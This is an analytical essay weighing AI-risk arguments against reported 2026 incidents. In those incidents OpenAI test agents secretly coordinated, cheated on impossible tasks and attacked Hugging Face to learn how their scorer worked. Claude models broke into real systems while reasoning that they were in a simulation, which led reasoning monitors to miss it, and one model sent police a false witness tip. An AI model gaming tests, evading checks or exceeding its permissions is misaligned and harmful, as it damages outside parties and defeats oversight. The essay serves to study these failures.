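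The two sides disagree about how hard it is to give a machine safeguards that keep working as it becomes more capable, and they could disagree about this even if they agreed about evolution. LeCun is optimistic. He doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence, and wants to replace them with systems that plan within built-in guardrails. He has compared making AI safe to making jet engines safe, which engineers did by improving them over decades.

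Other sceptics emphasize the difference between optimizing and wanting. Jan Krikke, in Asia Times, traces Western fears of AI to *The Terminator* and *WarGames*, a 1983 film about a computer that controls American nuclear missiles. When AlphaGo played a brilliant move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, experts called it intuitive, but the program was only searching for high-scoring moves. Krikke thinks language models that deceive their testers are also only optimizing, and that people who say a model "wants power" are repeating the experts' mistake. He also writes that the computer in *WarGames* considers mutual annihilation the only winning move, but in the film it learns that the only winning move is not to play.

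Krikke's distinction is a good reason not to attribute human feelings to software, but it doesn't refute Omohundro's argument, because his chess robot doesn't need feelings either. Krikke himself describes the deceptive behaviour as instrumentally useful for getting a reward, which is most of what Omohundro claimed.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more practical objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that companies will not put an AI in charge of anything important until it has proved reliable in less important work, so a system that pursued its goals in absurd or harmful ways would fail long before it could do great damage.

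### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR, examined what happened next. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

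Roughly 30 to 40 percent of the tasks in the test had no legitimate solution. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had got the answer, so they looked for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

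Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

They did not have time to check this sorting closely, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

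The first accounts made the agents seem more innocent. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that they might not have considered their actions cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things." OpenAI had also denied any malicious intent. Wijk and colleagues found no malice either, but found that agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task and carried on. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real person to ask for access to data. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks.

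Some agents close to the end of their allotted work also ran experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts, so that the others could learn from the results. Agents acting as recruiters sometimes pressured others to volunteer. In its reasoning, one agent mentioned a reluctance to throw away its remaining budget, then concluded that the information would be worth more to the group.

These agents lacked a strong instinct to survive, which would not surprise Zador and LeCun. They did collect passwords, internet access and control over other computers because these were useful for passing a test, and that would not surprise Omohundro. The volunteers are a weak test of self-preservation, though, because many already believed they would fail and so thought they had little to lose.

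### Claude on the real internet

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into real systems in three incidents, and in September it added a fourth, from January. In all four, the model was given an invented scenario and told to find a secret on a target computer. It was also told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected.

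The incident that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. The model wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic accepted this explanation. Researchers later restarted the model from various points in the record and gave it clearer signs that the situation was real, but its behaviour changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness.

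Yudkowsky complained that people treat invented events as if they had observed them. Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake in its reasoning, treating real events as part of an invented exercise. This mistake can also mislead anyone who relies on that reasoning. Anthropic tested automated monitors that read what a model writes as it works, and found that they would have missed this incident because they accepted the model's account that nothing was real.

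The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed attacking it was part of the exercise because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model stopped once it realized its surroundings were real, although it kept attacking in most reruns.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less serious cases. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the practical effects were minimal.

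Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to remember someone in the area who matched the description. A false witness statement from a chatbot is less dramatic than what happens in action films, so people who get their ideas about AI from films overlook this kind of harm.

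### How much of this was in the film?

The incidents share some features with the *Terminator* films, but not the ones most people would think of first.

| In the film | Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's four break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| The machine wakes up | No sign of this | No sign of this |
| It hates or fears humans | No sign of this | No sign of this |
| It openly declares war | No | No |
| One mind is in command | No, many agents with several coordinators | No, separate agents working alone |
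| It fights to survive | No, it mainly wanted to pass a test | No, it wanted to finish an exercise |
| It acts without permission | Yes | Yes |
| Machines work together | Yes | No |

Nobody tested whether the agents were conscious, but the events can be explained without assuming that they had become so. The trouble at OpenAI started with impossible tasks, and the trouble at Anthropic started with a faulty setup.

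The agents in the Hugging Face attack were less united than Skynet's robots. They cooperated easily, perhaps partly because about 95 percent were copies of the same model, but they also overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to wait and posted under the wrong names. Some eventually began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could tell who had sent them.

Cheating on a test is fairly human, and the agents often sounded human. They wrote about fairness and keeping commitments, and one wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it discovered the message board. Krikke's warning is useful here because exclamations learned from human text are weak evidence of what caused the behaviour.

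Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a July column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, complained that few people seemed ready to face what the attack implied. After METR's report came out, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote, as Platformer quoted him, that if the events had been a story on LessWrong, it would have been dismissed as "too on the nose." He was guessing how readers would react, but readers who reacted that way would have made the reverse error, rejecting events that really happened because they seemed too much like fiction.

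Someone could also make that error by concluding that the fear of AI was unfounded because so many features of the film were missing. Omohundro's argument doesn't involve an awakening, hatred or a declaration of war, so their absence doesn't count against it.

### What the incidents can't show about stronger systems

The same event can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another, as some invented figures show. Suppose an attack like the one on Hugging Face had a 60 percent chance of happening by now if present-day agents will knowingly exceed their instructions when this seems to help them finish a task, and a 3 percent chance if they won't. The likelihood ratio is then 20. For the claim that a far more capable AI would try to seize power from humanity, the chances of such an attack might be 50 percent if the claim is true and 40 percent if it is false. That ratio is only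 1.25, which raises a probability of 10 percent to about 12. People who think power-seeking grows out of the tendency to exceed instructions would choose a larger second ratio.

The incidents are also difficult to turn into a rate. The 700 attackers were at most a few percent of the agents OpenAI launched. But of the 533 agents that were active during the attack and had already spent at least four hours on the message board, more than 90 percent joined in. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as its four, which involved seven runs. Most of those transcripts were not from hacking exercises, so dividing seven by 481 million would give a meaninglessly low rate. In all the break-ins, the developers had asked the models to hack something and had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary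 use.

These faults appeared in tests, before anyone had put the agents in charge of anything important, which gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. However, a test can protect the public from an unreliable system only if it keeps the system contained, and several of these models were already good enough at hacking to harm outsiders during the tests.

Greater ability could make such incidents more or less likely. A more capable agent might have discovered that nobody was checking how it got its answers, and not broken into Hugging Face. It might also have broken in and hidden the evidence. Newer models don't always behave worse. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. But the newer models took those actions only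 after stating that their environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

Concealment is the hardest question to settle from the record. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often tried to evade automated checks but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. The model also tended to adopt the agents' point of view, so it may have missed or excused some deception. OpenAI had limited the investigation to certain dates and questions, so it did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

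A list of known incidents also leaves out any that nobody noticed. It would include no successful concealment whether or not AI systems could conceal their actions, so the absence of such cases is almost no evidence of whether they can. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get." That was her personal view, and we can't confirm it from the July transcripts, because they come from agents that made little effort to hide from people.
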